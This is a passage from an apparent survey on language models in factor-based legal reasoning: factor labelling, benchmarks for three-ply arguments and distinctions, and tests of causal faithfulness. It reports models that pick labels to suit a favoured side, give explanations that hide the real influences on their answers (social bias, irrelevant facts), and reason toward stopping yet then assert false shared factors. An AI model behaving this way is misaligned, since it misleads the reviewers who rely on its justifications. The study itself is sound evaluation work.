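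*Automatically classifying case texts and predicting outcomes* (Ashley and Brüninghaus, 2009) describes a combined program that fed SMILE's labels directly into IBP. IBP's accuracy fell to roughly 70%, a drop that may understate how poor the labels were. If SMILE had found no factors at all, the open-source version of IBP would have treated no issue as raised and found for the plaintiff, which would have been correct in every case the plaintiff won. A correct outcome is therefore weak evidence that the labels were right.

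Falakmasir and Ashley later trained simple classifiers on the full text of opinions, using 172 trade secret cases that experts had labelled. Their best method raised the average combined score to 0.59. The table shows that method's results for F25 and for the factors in the invented cases.

| Factor | Precision | Recall | Combined score | Test cases with the factor |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| F4 Nondisclosure agreement | 0.78 | 0.44 | 0.56 | 16 |
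| F6 Security measures | 0.76 | 0.90 | 0.83 | 29 |
| F10 Disclosure to outsiders | 1.00 | 0.38 | 0.55 | 8 |
| F15 Unique product | 1.00 | 0.30 | 0.46 | 10 |
| F16 Reverse-engineerable | 0 | 0 | 0 | 4 |
| F25 Reverse-engineered | 1.00 | 0.60 | 0.75 | 5 |
| F27 Disclosure in a public forum | 1.00 | 0.33 | 0.50 | 12 |

The classifiers seldom assigned a factor that was absent, but they missed about half of those present. At these rates, they would find all four factors in Arden's case less than 5% of the time if the misses were independent. Some also learned accidental patterns. The words that best predicted security measures included "hinged" and "snap", which probably came from the products in a few of the cases.

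Language models made it possible to label cases from written definitions. In *Can GPT Alleviate the Burden of Annotation?* (2023), Gray, Savelka and colleagues gave GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 almost the same guidelines that human annotators had used for the 18 vehicle stop factors. The models labelled every sentence of an opinion. An expert labelled some of the same opinions, and two law students labelled opinions with and without the models' suggestions.

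| Compared with the expert | Sentences labelled alike | Agreement beyond chance (kappa) | Overlap of factors per case |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 76% | 0.39 | 0.56 |
| GPT-4 | 80% | 0.41 | 0.63 |
| Students alone | 91% | 0.57 | 0.73 |
| Students shown GPT-3.5's labels | 90% | 0.56 | 0.73 |
| Students shown GPT-4's labels | 90% | 0.57 | 0.79 |

The percentages of matching sentences are misleading. Roughly 90% of sentences contain no factor, so a labeller that never found one would probably have agreed with the expert more often than GPT-4 did. The last column is more useful for factor-based arguments. It gives the number of factors both labellers found in a case divided by the number either found. If an expert labelled Arden's case F4, F6, F10 and F15 and a model replaced F15 with F16, the overlap would be three out of five, or 0.6. GPT-4 was therefore about one wrong factor away from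 the expert in a case of this size. The students didn't fully match the expert either, which suggests that some labels are open to argument.

Opposing lawyers also disagree. In *Prose and Cons*, Abrams and Choi studied police stops of pedestrians in a large American city, using attorneys' judgements of whether each stop was legal based on the officers' written accounts. Experts working for the plaintiffs and for the city agreed in 87.0% of cases. A version of GPT-4.1 trained on the judgements of the plaintiffs' attorneys matched those attorneys 90.1% of the time. The model may have learned the attorneys' leanings along with the law, so its higher agreement with them doesn't necessarily make it a better judge of legality than the city's experts. The plaintiffs' attorneys judged 80.3% of the stops legal, so always answering "legal" would have matched them about 80% of the time.

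However, the model's accuracy rose to 95% on the 85% of stops it was most confident about. A factor labeller with equally reliable confidence could label the clear cases and send the rest to a person.

By 2026, language models could label simple passages very well. For their study of internal signals, Zhang and Ashley had one model write short passages illustrating each trade secret factor. A second model labelled them, and a third settled disagreements. A person who checked 220 passages without seeing the labels agreed with the labels on 217. But the passages were two to four sentences long, and the researchers had discarded any in which the models didn't confirm the intended factor. Counting words and word pairs was also enough to distinguish the factors almost perfectly. Real case files are much harder to label because they contain disputed facts and the evidence is spread over many pages.

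### Could be, or was, reverse-engineered

F16 and F25 are easy to confuse because passages about them use the same words. If, according to Arden's file, an independent chemist could work out the curing method from a coated turbine blade, F16 applies. If the file records that Brock bought a blade and worked out the method from it, F25 applies too. If Brock tried and failed, F25 doesn't apply, and the failure is some evidence against F16.

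The classifiers in the table scored 0.75 on F25 and zero on F16, perhaps partly because they had only one training case with F16. The word "reverse" was also among the best predictors of F25, and a classifier that relies on it can't distinguish being able to reverse-engineer something from having done it. Zhang and Ashley found that even inside one small language model, the same signal was the best single indicator of both factors.

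Whether a case is assigned F16 or F25 can change the verdict. Adding F16 to the new case creates a conflict with the unique product (F15) on the issue of value. IBP finds no precedent with both factors, so it drops F15. It then finds precedent A, which the plaintiff won, so Arden still wins. Adding F25 instead affects the issues of use and improper means, where Arden has no factors. Brock wins both issues, so Arden can't show misappropriation and loses the case.

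Assigning factors can be difficult even for people with legal experience, because the evidence is sometimes uncertain. In *Mason*, the Lynchburg Lemonade case, experts assigned F16 because a witness testified that he could duplicate the recipe after tasting the drink. They had to judge whether one witness's claim was enough, and the label F16 doesn't record that judgement.

### Labels chosen to fit an outcome

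Mistakes like these may favour either side. A more serious problem arises when a model already favours one side and chooses labels to suit it. This could easily happen in the variant, in which Arden's chief chemist spoke at a trade fair.

A language model that favoured Arden could classify the talk as just another disclosure to outsiders (F10), on the ground that the audience was small and came from the trade. One that favoured Brock could omit the nondisclosure agreement (F4), on the ground that it covered only what the technicians saw inside the plant. Either choice is enough to decide the case under the result model.

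| Labels for the variant | What the precedents require |
|---|---|
| F4, F6, F10, F27 | Nothing: neither precedent binds |
| F4, F6, F10 | Arden wins, because its case is at least as strong as the plaintiff's in A |
| F6, F10, F27 | Brock wins, because the factors are the same as in B |

Either justification would pass the usual checks, because every factor it cites is in the file, the comparison with the precedent is correct, and the decision follows the result model. The mistake is in a factor the justification doesn't mention. A reviewer could expose it by deleting the talk from the file and running the language model again, but the justification would give them no reason to try this.

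A label chosen this way resembles the value a model invented in the trigonometry experiment to reach the hinted answer, but it is harder to refute than a number because many labels are partly a matter of opinion.

Abrams and Choi point out that judges, too, probably describe the facts selectively to support their decisions, which makes opinions a poor source for testing predictions. A judge who is about to rule against a plaintiff might call its security measures perfunctory, and an analyst reading the opinion would then be less likely to assign F6. This also casts some doubt on IBP's 91%. The analysts worked from decided cases and probably knew who had won, so their labels may have made the outcomes look more predictable than they were.

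### Keeping the outcome out of the labels

The most direct remedy is to assign the factors before anyone considers who should win. One model could label the case file using the facts and the factor definitions, without seeing a draft decision, and another could decide the case from those labels. Bench-Capon notes that the case summaries used with SMILE contained no phrases about the outcome.

Sesodia and colleagues warn that even with the verdict removed, a text can reveal the outcome through details of how the court applied the law. A capable model given Arden's file might also infer who deserves to win without being asked. Asking the model about one factor at a time, and showing it only the relevant passages, would make it harder to fit the labels to an outcome. But this could also hide important facts, such as a confidentiality clause on another page that changes F10 to F12.

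Instructions alone may not prevent hindsight from affecting judgments. In Abrams and Choi's study, the attorneys had to judge each stop on what the officer knew beforehand, so finding drugs could not justify it afterwards. But they read the officer's whole account, which could include what the search found, and this may have influenced them.

A second annotator can catch the first one's errors if they work independently. In the vehicle stop study, Gray and colleagues worried that students would simply accept GPT-4's suggestions. They concluded that this hadn't happened, because the students agreed with GPT-4 only slightly more often than the expert did (on 86% of sentences, compared with 80%). The students also reported working faster. But an annotator who has seen the first labels can't provide a fully independent check, and the comparison involved only two students.

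Two annotators can also share a mistake. The newcomer and the language models all accepted an officer's training as a factor, so comparing their lists would not have revealed the problem. In Zhang and Ashley's procedure, the third model saw only disagreements, so it could not correct an error that the first two shared. Giving the annotators opposite aims may work better. One would label the file as Arden's lawyer and the other as Brock's, each citing evidence. A factor that both accept is probably safe to keep, and a human reviewer can examine the rest. In the variant, both would probably accept F10, while F27 and F4 would go to the reviewer.

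Requiring a quoted passage for each factor takes little effort and catches a different kind of error. Falakmasir and Ashley follow the rule that at least one sentence in the text must support a factor. A program can confirm that the quoted sentence is in the file, and a reviewer can compare it with the factor's definition. For example, the witness's statement in *Mason* supports F16, but a reader can see that it doesn't support F25.

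Quoting passages for the factors that are present does not reveal any that the model left out. For each factor it marks as absent, the model should therefore quote the passage that comes closest to supporting it and explain why that passage is not enough. Mumford and colleagues similarly suggest that users should be able to ask why a factor is absent. To leave out F27, a model would have to quote the trade fair talk and argue that the fair was not a public forum. It could still choose an irrelevant passage, so a separate model should search the file for sentences that might support any factor. GPT-4 was already fairly good at this in 2023. It assigned some factor, though not always the right one, to 89% of the sentences in which the expert found one.

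Some labels will still be disputed, and a reviewer can run the case with and without each one to see whether it changes the result. In the new case, IBP predicts a win for Arden whether or not the analyst includes the unique product (F15), so nobody needs to settle how unique the coating is. In the variant, adding F27 changes the prediction from Arden to Brock, so the reviewer's time is best spent on what happened at the trade fair.

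## How well language models argue in the factor format

Even if the list of factors in Arden's file is perfect, and the reviewer and both parties agree on it, a language model can still argue badly from it. Several researchers have tested the arguing step alone by giving models the factors instead of the case text.

### Three-ply arguments

In May 2025, Zhang and colleagues tested eight models on the three-ply argument that HYPO introduced. Each model received a new case and two precedents as lists of factors and had to write all three plies, arguing for both sides. A program generated the cases, giving each about 12 of CATO's 26 factors. The instructions included a complete example and required the model to stop if the new case shared no factor with the precedents.

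GPT-4.1 then read each argument and listed the factors that it attributed to each case. Let N be the total number of factors in the three cases, counting a factor once for every case that has it. The two main scores are:

accuracy = 1 − (factors attributed to a case that lacks them) / N

use = (factors attributed to a case that has them) / N

The new case and precedents A and B have 11 factors in total. An argument that mentions all 11 but also wrongly puts the public disclosure (F27) in the new case scores 91% on accuracy and 100% on use. One that mentions only that the new case and A share F4 and F6 scores 100% on accuracy and 36% on use.

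The three tests each used 30 sets of cases. In the first, the plaintiff's precedent came before the defendant's. In the second, the order was reversed, and the model had to work out from the outcomes which side could use which precedent. In the third, the new case shared no factors with either precedent, so the model should have stopped.

| Model | Accuracy, test 1 | Accuracy, test 2 | Accuracy, test 3 | Use, test 1 | Use, test 2 | Stopped, test 3 |
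|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 99.6% | 97.4% | 99.2% | 85.2% | 76.6% | 86.7% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 97.0% | 96.8% | 88.4% | 42.5% | 49.6% | 0% |
| Llama 3 70B | 96.4% | 97.8% | 91.6% | 77.5% | 74.6% | 3.3% |
| Llama 3 8B | 92.4% | 93.5% | 84.9% | 64.6% | 61.4% | 0% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 97.0% | 98.2% | 94.4% | 54.0% | 51.4% | 50.0% |
| Llama 4 Scout | 96.5% | 97.2% | 86.7% | 69.5% | 63.8% | 0% |
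| DeepSeek-R1-Distill 70B | 91.4% | 90.3% | 88.9% | 72.6% | 69.6% | 23.3% |
| QwQ 32B | 91.7% | 90.8% | 90.1% | 61.4% | 52.5% | 56.7% |

Every model scored above 90% on accuracy in the first two tests. But accuracy was calculated by dividing the errors by the number of factors in the cases rather than in the argument, which inflates the scores of models that mention few factors. In the first test, about 7% of the factors that GPT-4o-mini cited were wrong, compared with 0.4% for GPT-4o and 12% for QwQ 32B.

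Some errors assign a real factor to the wrong case. GPT-4o, for example, once listed F21 (the defendant knew the information was confidential) as common to the new case and a precedent that lacked it. Such a mistake matters more than its effect on the score suggests, because shared factors make a precedent relevant.

Omissions were much more common. Llama 3 8B overlooked that a former employee had brought the plaintiff's tools to the defendant (F7) in both the new case and the precedent. Citing this shared factor would have strengthened the plaintiff's analogy. The use score treats leaving out a helpful factor the same as leaving out one that hurts the arguer's own side, but the second is worse for a reviewer. An argument that Arden should win because of F4 and F6, with no mention of the disclosure to customers (F10), is grounded but misleading.

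In the third test, three models never stopped, and their arguments contained roughly four or five false attributions each. DeepSeek's model wrote in its reasoning that it should check for common factors and stop if there were none. It then argued, falsely, that the new case and the precedent shared two factors.

The accuracy score measures grounding, and the use score measures completeness. Neither measures whether an argument makes sense. For example, an argument for Brock that wrongly used F16 to distinguish precedent A would lose no points.

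### Adding a checker

Zhang and Ashley (2025), in *Mitigating Manipulation and Enhancing Persuasion*, tried to reduce these errors by giving copies of a model different jobs. One copy writes the argument. Another, the factor analyst, compares the argument with the lists, reports any factor that isn't on them, and orders a stop if the cases provide no basis for an argument. A third, the argument polisher, then suggests improvements to the wording and the use of factors. The writer revises at most once, and the other two check the revision. The copies repeat these steps for each ply.

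Zhang and Ashley tested four models on 90 sets of cases per scenario, with four to six factors in each case. In one scenario, a defendant had won the precedent meant for the plaintiff, and vice versa. In another, the new case shared no factors with the precedents. The correct response to both was to stop. The last two columns of the table cover ordinary cases that gave both sides something to argue.

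| Model | Stopped, winners reversed: alone | Team | Stopped, nothing shared: alone | Team | Factors used: alone | Team |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0% | 73.3% | 0% | 13.3% | 87.5% | 90.3% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 0% | 92.2% | 0% | 26.7% | 76.6% | 88.6% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 0% | 87.8% | 5.6% | 87.8% | 93.3% | 94.2% |
| Llama 4 Scout | 1.1% | 92.2% | 0% | 42.2% | 90.0% | 96.5% |

The teams also invented fewer factors. When the cases had no factors in common, GPT-4o-mini's accuracy rose from 78.1% alone to 91.7% in a team. In one such example, GPT-4o-mini working alone argued that the new case and the defendant's precedent both involved disclosure to outsiders (F10) and disclosure in a public forum (F27). The new case had neither factor, and when the team handled the same example, its analyst ordered a stop.

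The improvement in stopping seems to come from the explicit check. When Zhang and Ashley used separate agents for the plaintiff and the defendant but no analyst, the models stopped in at most 7% of cases. The analyst also can't have stopped many legitimate arguments. A stopped argument uses no factors, and average factor use was at least 88.6%, so the analyst can have wrongly stopped the argument in no more than about 11% of cases.

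The results depend heavily on the set-up, though. In cases with no shared factors, GPT-4o stopped 87% of the time in the first study but never in the second, where even the team stopped only 13% of the time. Maverick working alone used 93% of the factors in the second study but only 54% in the first, perhaps because the earlier cases had more than twice as many. The scoring of the scenario with reversed winners is also debatable. A model that noticed the reversal and swapped the precedents passed in the first study but would have failed in the second.

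The stopping decision doesn't require a language model. Once the cases are lists of factors, an ordinary program can check without error whether two lists have any in common.

### Distinctions that a program can score

Zhang, Gray and colleagues (2026), in *Thinking Longer, Not Always Smarter*, used such a program to score models on CATO's treatment of distinctions. Their solver works out the correct answer by applying fixed rules. Each problem contained a new case and a precedent with four factors each, and there were 253 problems for each of three tasks:

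1. List all the distinctions.
2. Decide whether one given distinction can be emphasised and whether it can be downplayed.
3. List all the significant distinctions, meaning those that one side can emphasise and the other can't downplay.

For the second and third tasks, the models also received CATO's factor hierarchy, with each link marked as strong or weak. In these rules, a factor "supports" the position of the side it favors on a concern, so F27 supports the defendant on whether the plaintiff tried to keep its secret.

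- **Path:** A path from a factor up to a concern is strong if all its links are strong. Otherwise it is weak.
- **Blocking:** An opposing factor in the same case blocks a weak path if it has a strong path to the same concern.
- **Effective support:** A factor gives effective support if its path is strong, or if its path is weak and nothing blocks it.
- **Emphasis:** A party can emphasise a distinction that effectively supports a concern if the other case has no effective support for that side on the concern.
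- **Downplaying:** A party can downplay a distinction that effectively supports a concern if the other case has alternative effective support for that side on the concern.

In the variant, the chief chemist's public talk (F27) is the only distinction between Arden's case and precedent A. Blocking matters on the issue of secrecy efforts (F102) because both F27 and the security measures (F6) link directly to it. If F6's link is strong and F27's is weak, F6 blocks F27, and the talk doesn't help Brock on this issue. If F27's link is strong, the talk helps Brock on this issue whatever Arden did to protect the method.

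Brock can then emphasise F27 if precedent A has no effective support for the defendant on secrecy efforts. F16 has no path to that issue, and F10 has only an indirect one. If F6's link is strong and any link in F10's path is weak, F6 blocks F10 in A, so Brock can emphasise F27.

Arden can still downplay F27 by moving to a different concern, whether outsiders knew the information or could get it (F105). Neither F4 nor F6 has a path to F105 among Aleven's links, so nothing can block F27 there in the variant, or F16 in A. Both cases therefore effectively support the defendant on F105, however strong the links are. So F27 isn't a significant distinction, and the correct answer to the third task is an empty list.

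Bench-Capon's account of HYPO leads to the opposite answer, because under that account F16 is too distantly related to F27 to cancel it. A reviewer can use a solver to apply either rule correctly, but not to decide which rule is better law.

| Model | List distinctions | Judge one distinction | List significant distinctions |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 100% | 92.09% | 23.32% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 100% | 85.77% | 21.74% |
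| Qwen3 235B, reasoning version | 100% | 78.66% | 33.99% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 100% | 77.08% | 22.53% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 100% | 64.82% | 11.46% |
| Qwen3 235B, non-reasoning version | 100% | 30.04% | 0% |

All six models date from 2025, and much stronger ones have appeared since, so these scores are probably a poor guide to what the best models can do in late 2026. The pattern is still informative. All six compared lists perfectly but had much more trouble combining the comparison with the hierarchy.

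The third task counts an answer as correct only if the whole list is right, which accounts for some of the drop. One problem that Zhang and colleagues discuss has four distinctions. If the models judged each of four distinctions independently, as accurately as on the second task, Qwen3's reasoning version would get the whole list right 38% of the time, close to its actual 34%. GPT-5 would do so 72% of the time, far above its actual 23%, so something else must also have lowered its score.

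The scores on the second task are harder to interpret because the paper describes two yes-or-no answers that both have to be right, but the printed instructions include only one question, whether the distinction is significant. If the models answered only that question, random guessing would score 50%, and Gemini 2.5 Flash's 65% would be unimpressive.

The two versions of Qwen3 also offer some evidence on whether a model needs to write out its reasoning about factors. Both listed distinctions perfectly, but the reasoning version did far better on the other two tasks. The versions were trained differently, which may explain some of the gap, but the result fits the earlier finding that models rely on written reasoning mainly when a task is hard.

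On the second task, GPT-5 wrote 45% more reasoning when it was wrong than when it was right, while Gemini 2.5 Pro wrote slightly less. Zhang and colleagues suggest that models get stuck in unproductive reasoning, but difficult problems could cause both the longer reasoning and the mistakes.

An exact answer also makes it easier to find where an argument failed. In one problem, GPT-OSS-120B listed the defendant's identical product (F18) as a significant distinction. Its reasoning included the claim that nothing in the precedent supported the plaintiff on the issue of improper means. It had missed the defendant's use of invasive techniques (F22), which supported the plaintiff on that issue.

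### Leaving the precedents as text

In all these tests, the precedents were already lists of factors. *Argumentative Reasoning with Language Models on Non-factorized Case Bases* (Fungwacharakorn, Zin and colleagues, 2025) leaves them as ordinary text and lists factors only for the new case. For each precedent, a language model decides whether the new case's factors cover the situation described. If they do, the model picks out which of those factors appear in the precedent. An ordinary program then decides the new case from these results. Because a model rereads the precedents for each new case, experts can add a factor to the list without anyone recoding the old cases.

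The program starts with a default outcome and considers only precedents whose factors are all present in the new case. A precedent with the opposite outcome defeats the default, unless a more specific precedent defeats it in turn. The rule ignores which side a factor favours, and this produces an odd result for Arden. Precedent A doesn't count because it contains F16, which the new case lacks, even though the absence of F16 makes Arden's position stronger. Precedent B doesn't count either, so the default decides the case. In the variant, B does count, and Brock wins.

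Fungwacharakorn and colleagues tested the method on invented credit card applications, using ten factors such as insufficient income. The models had to predict what the rule would decide, given ten precedents. For comparison, the models also answered directly from a single prompt containing all the cases, with or without instructions for applying the rule. The table shows GPT-4o's accuracy, averaged over the two possible defaults.

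| Factors in the new case | Direct answer, no instructions | Direct answer, with instructions | Precedents read separately, program decides |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | 57% | 59% | 35% |
| 8 | 54% | 50% | 70% |
| 10 | 49% | 36% | 97% |

The researchers conclude that symbolic reasoning matters more as the number of factors grows, but the reading step also becomes easier. A new case with all ten factors covers every possible precedent, so a model that always answers "yes" is always right. When the new case has six of the ten factors, "yes" is right for only about 6% of possible precedents, and the models said "yes" too often. The 97% is therefore weak evidence that the method would work on real cases.

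The direct answers are more worrying for anyone who wants to rely on a model's stated method. The models received the rule step by step, with an instruction to ignore whether a factor was positive or negative, but they sometimes just counted the positive and negative factors.

### Scoring against a court's issues

Few areas of law have a list of factors, but courts in every area deal with issues. In *Evaluating Legal Reasoning Traces with Legal Issue Tree Rubrics*, Lee, On and colleagues (2025) used issues to score free-form reasoning. They had a language model turn 24,406 Korean civil and administrative judgments into trees. The plaintiff's claim is at the root, and each issue below it has the parties' arguments and the court's conclusion. They checked and corrected the 300 trees they used for testing.

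The model being tested receives the facts and the claim, then writes its reasoning and predicts the court's order. Suppose the tree has N issues below the root, the reasoning mentions m of them, and it reaches the court's conclusion on k. The score out of 10 is:

score = 5 (if the predicted order is right) + 2m/N + 3k/N

If a court had decided Arden's case on value, secrecy efforts, use and confidential relationship, N would be 4. A model that correctly found for Arden but never mentioned use and reached the wrong conclusion on secrecy efforts would score 5 + 1.5 + 1.5 = 8.

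Two groups of lawyers scored 44 answers this way and agreed closely, with a Krippendorff's alpha of 0.87 (1 is perfect agreement). The lawyers agreed less with the GPT and Gemini models, with alphas of 0.62 to 0.74. The model the researchers examined most closely often gave credit for a legal concept that was similar to the court's but not the same. Still, language models agreed with one another more when they scored each issue separately than when they gave an overall mark out of ten, even though they had the full judgment for the overall mark.

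GPT-4.1 did best of the 12 models tested, with an average of 5.71. In one case, an insurer had to pay for a death only if the accident was sudden, fortuitous and external. EXAONE 3.5 never divided the question of whether the insurer had to pay into these three conditions. OpenAI's o3 misjudged one of them because it wrongly concluded from a paramedic's report that the person had choked. Models were much more likely to get an issue wrong if they had missed or misjudged the smaller issues it depended on.

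Lee and colleagues also used the score as a reward to train a small model, Gemma 3 4B. Training improved its predicted orders and its conclusions on issues, but the model covered fewer issues. A developer who trains on a score like this could therefore end up with justifications that contain fewer mistakes but leave more out. Giving the model relevant statutes and cases, instead of training it, improved all three parts of the score.

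An issue tree contains only what one court discussed, so a model gets no credit for a good argument that the court never addressed. The facts given to the models come from the whole judgment, including the court's reasoning, so they may hint at the outcome. *Can LLMs Reason in a Legally Meaningful Manner?* (2026) describes a similar approach for newer models, including GPT-5.4. A judge compares a model's assessment of a European human rights case with the Court's own, marking whether each of four steps is present and how comprehensive it is.

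### What a solver can check

Lee and colleagues still need a language model to decide whether a passage of prose covers an issue, whereas a solver can directly check an argument made with factors. For example, the statement that precedent A contains F4, F6 and F10 is either true or false. *Stress-Testing the Reasoning Competence of LLMs With Proofs Under Minimal Formalism* (2026) argues that formal languages make reasoning errors mechanically detectable, while the ambiguity of ordinary language often hides them.

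Style also doesn't affect a solver, but a language model acting as a judge might be swayed by how well an advocate writes. *Assessing and Explaining the Persuadability of Large Language Models* (2026) investigates this by having models write arguments either from the facts alone or from the facts and a summary of the arguments in the real case. If adding the summary makes little difference to which advocate persuades the judge, presentation probably matters more than content.

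*Closing the Loop* (2026) proposes using a formal verifier to accept or reject each step of a model's legal analysis, and using the results as a reward in training. Applied to arguments written with factors, such training could well reduce the mistakes in the experiments above. But it would reward the model for writing arguments that pass the check, whether or not they have anything to do with the model's decisions.

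In the three-ply experiments, the models were told to argue for both sides and didn't have to decide who should win. A model that can argue both sides well can defend either verdict. For example, the model that always finds for whichever company the file names first can, in the variant, defend a decision for Arden by citing precedent A and downplaying the public talk, or a decision for Brock by citing precedent B.

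The solver would accept both arguments, since every factor, comparison and link in them is correct. The order of the names decided the case both times, and neither argument mentions it.

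## Testing whether the cited factors caused the answer

A reviewer could detect the model's bias toward first-named companies by rewriting Arden's file to name Brock first, because the decision would change even though the facts stayed the same. The same method can test the reasons a justification gives, such as the nondisclosure agreement (F4). Matton and colleagues used such edits to compute a score for causal faithfulness.

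### From edits to a score

Matton and colleagues call each piece of information a concept. In their question about two nursing candidates, age and gender are concepts. A second language model helps with three of the procedure's four steps.

1. The helper lists the concepts in a question and other values that each could plausibly have.
2. It rewrites the question once for each change, either replacing a concept's value or removing the information, and leaves the rest alone.
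3. The tested model answers the original and every rewritten question many times, with an explanation each time.
4. The helper reads the explanations and judges which concepts each one presents as influential.

The causal effect of concept C in question x is the average change in the model's answers:

CE(x, C) = average, over the alternative values c′, of KL(answers when C is c′ ‖ original answers)

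KL stands for Kullback–Leibler divergence, a measure of how far apart two probability distributions are. If the model gives answer y with probability P(y) before an edit and Q(y) after it, then

KL(Q ‖ P) = sum over all answers y of Q(y) × ln(Q(y) / P(y))

This is zero if the edit changes nothing, and it grows as the answers move further from the original ones.

The explanation-implied effect is a citation rate:

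EE(x, C) = average, over the original and edited versions of x, of the probability that an explanation presents C as influential

Causal concept faithfulness is the correlation between the two:

F(x) = Pearson correlation, across the concepts in x, of CE(x, C) and EE(x, C)

A score near 1 means that the explanations cite concepts roughly in proportion to their effects. A score near 0 means that citation rates have little relation to those effects. The score for a set of questions is the average over the questions.

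A question may contain only a few concepts, so estimates for one question are noisy. Matton and colleagues therefore fitted one statistical model to all the questions, assuming that concepts of the same kind have effects of similar size.

### What the first experiments found

They tried this on three models in use in 2024, all since superseded. They used two tasks with 30 questions each, and each model answered every question 50 times. The table shows the scores, with 90% credible intervals in brackets.

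| Model | Social bias questions | Medical exam questions |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 0.75 (0.42 to 1.00) | 0.50 (0.18 to 0.77) |
| GPT-4o | 0.56 (0.24 to 0.86) | 0.34 (0.05 to 0.65) |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 0.62 (0.28 to 0.91) | 0.30 (0.01 to 0.59) |

The intervals overlap so much that the ranking means little. The individual questions are more informative. In one, a rich man and a low-income man are helping at a bake sale. The low-income man asks for help with the measurements, the rich man checks the oven, and the model has to say who is generally incompetent. GPT-4o nearly always answered that this was undetermined, citing the ambiguity of what the men were doing. But when the researchers removed the men's wealth from the question, it often chose the man who asked for help. No explanation mentioned wealth, which had an effect of 0.64, while every explanation mentioned the men's tasks, which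 had an effect of 0.03. Matton and colleagues suggest that safety training had made the model cautious about questions that mention social identity.

GPT-3.5 showed a worse bias. When the researchers swapped the men's wealth, so that the man asking for help was the rich one, the model became more than twice as likely to choose him. Its explanations almost never cited wealth either. GPT-3.5's explanations omitted the influence of social bias more often than GPT-4o's did, even though GPT-3.5 had the higher faithfulness score.

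A medical question described a 19-year-old with signs of an eating disorder who had collapsed at cheerleading practice. Her mental state on arrival affected Claude's choice of treatment more than any other concept (0.32), but Claude's explanations never mentioned it. They almost always cited her vital signs (0.07) and her refusal of further treatment (0.10), so a doctor reading them would have checked evidence that had less effect on the choice.

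### What a factor list adds

The helper model has to draw up a new list of concepts for each free-form question, whereas the list of factors and their definitions are already fixed. After deleting the nondisclosure agreement (F4), an annotator can confirm that this factor is gone and that the security measures (F6) are still there. Because F4 means the same thing in every case, a developer can also measure its effect across hundreds of files. Omissions are also easier to see, because a reader can check whether a justification in factor form cites the disclosure to outsiders (F10).

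Factor edits should also stay useful as models improve. Mayne, Kang and colleagues (2026) point out in *A Positive Case for Faithfulness* that hint tests work only while hints influence models' answers. A better model will ignore a planted hint, but it should still respond when a relevant fact is removed.

### A worked example

Suppose a model finds for Arden in 80% of its runs on the new case. The file mentions in passing that Arden is a small company, which is not one of CATO's factors. A reviewer removes one item at a time from the file and reruns the model. The citation rates below come from runs on the original file, since an explanation can't cite a removed item.

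| Information removed | Decisions for Arden | Causal effect | Explanations citing it |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 80% | | |
| F4 nondisclosure agreement | 78% | 0.001 | 95% |
| F6 security measures | 35% | 0.477 | 60% |
| Arden's size | 60% | 0.105 | 0% |

For F6, the calculation is 0.35 × ln(0.35/0.80) + 0.65 × ln(0.65/0.20) ≈ 0.477. The correlation between the last two columns is about −0.06, so the citation rates don't predict which factors affected the decision. The explanations nearly always cite an agreement that hardly affects the decision, and they never cite the company's size, which does affect it.

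The rows are more useful than the correlation, which can fall even when the explanations become more honest. For example, if the explanations cited the influence of Arden's size 60% of the time, the correlation would fall to about −0.67. Citing size more often lowers the correlation because the effect of size is below the average of the three effects.

In *Verbosity Tradeoffs and the Impact of Scale*, Siegel, Heess and colleagues (2025) inserted random adjectives and adverbs into everyday reasoning questions and checked whether 75 models mentioned the words that changed their answers. They found a related problem in that the insertions rarely changed an answer. On one set of questions, only 1.4% of insertions changed the answer of Qwen 2.5 72B.

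The correlation can mislead when few edits influence the answer. If explanations mention 80% of the edits that matter and 20% of those that don't, the formula that Siegel and colleagues derive gives a correlation of 0.60 when half the edits matter, but only about 0.15 when one in a hundred does. When influential edits are rare, mentioning edits that don't matter lowers the score much more than omitting ones that do. Short explanations therefore look more faithful, even though an omitted influence is usually the worse fault for a legal reviewer.

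Their alternative is to request explanations of several lengths and measure how well mentions in those explanations separate influential edits from the rest. The result doesn't depend on how rare influential edits are. To apply this to factors, a reviewer could ask a model for its most important factor, then its top two, and so on. This would also expose a model that avoids omissions by citing every factor in the file.

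### Which way the answer moves

KL divergence measures the size of a change but not its direction. If removing F4 had raised Arden's share of decisions to 82%, the effect would still have been about 0.001, even though the model would have been counting the agreement in Brock's favor.

Since a factor always favours the same side, a reviewer can test the direction too. Let p(X) be the probability that the model finds for the plaintiff in case X. For any plaintiff factor f and defendant factor d that X lacks,

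p(X with f added) ≥ p(X)

p(X with d added) ≤ p(X)

Adding a factor that favors the plaintiff should never help the defendant. The reviewer can test this without knowing who ought to win, so the test works even on cases that experts would dispute.

*Which Changes Matter?* (2026) proposes a more demanding test for legal models. It divides edits into irrelevant ones, which should not change the outcome, and material ones, which should. The first score is the share of irrelevant edits after which the model's answer stays the same, and the second is the share of material edits after which it changes. Someone must first decide what the law requires after each edit. As its formula is written, the second score is also raised by material edits where the model is wrong both before and after, as long as its answer changes.

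The direction test detects when a model responds to a factor in the wrong direction, but not when it ignores the factor, so a model that always finds for the plaintiff passes. A program with a perfectly faithful trace can also fail the test. Suppose IBP had only two precedents on secrecy efforts. The plaintiff won the first, with only F6 and F10, and the defendant won the second, with only F4 and F10. IBP would decide the issue for a new plaintiff with F6 and F10. If that plaintiff also had a nondisclosure agreement (F4), no precedent would match all three factors, the two partial searches would disagree, and IBP would abstain. The plaintiff would no longer win the issue because of an added strength, and the trace would report exactly how that happened.

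Chance can also produce apparent failures. With 50 runs of each version and a true rate near 80%, differences of up to about 16 percentage points can plausibly arise by chance. A reviewer should look for larger reversals, or for smaller ones that recur across many cases.

### Accurate models that had not learned the law

A model can predict outcomes well while ignoring part of the law. *Discovering the Rationale of Decisions* (Steging, Renooij and Verheij, 2021) showed this with small neural networks, which are far simpler than language models. It repeated a 1993 experiment by Bench-Capon on an invented welfare benefit for people visiting a spouse in hospital. Applicants had to meet six conditions, including being of pensionable age (60 for women, 65 for men) and living within 50 miles of the hospital if the spouse was an in-patient, or at least 50 miles away if an out-patient.

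Networks trained on 2,400 cases were right about 99% of the time on ordinary test cases. The researchers also built test cases in which the applicant met every condition except possibly the one about age. Accuracy fell to 50–53% on these cases and to 50%, the same as chance, on similar cases for the distance condition.

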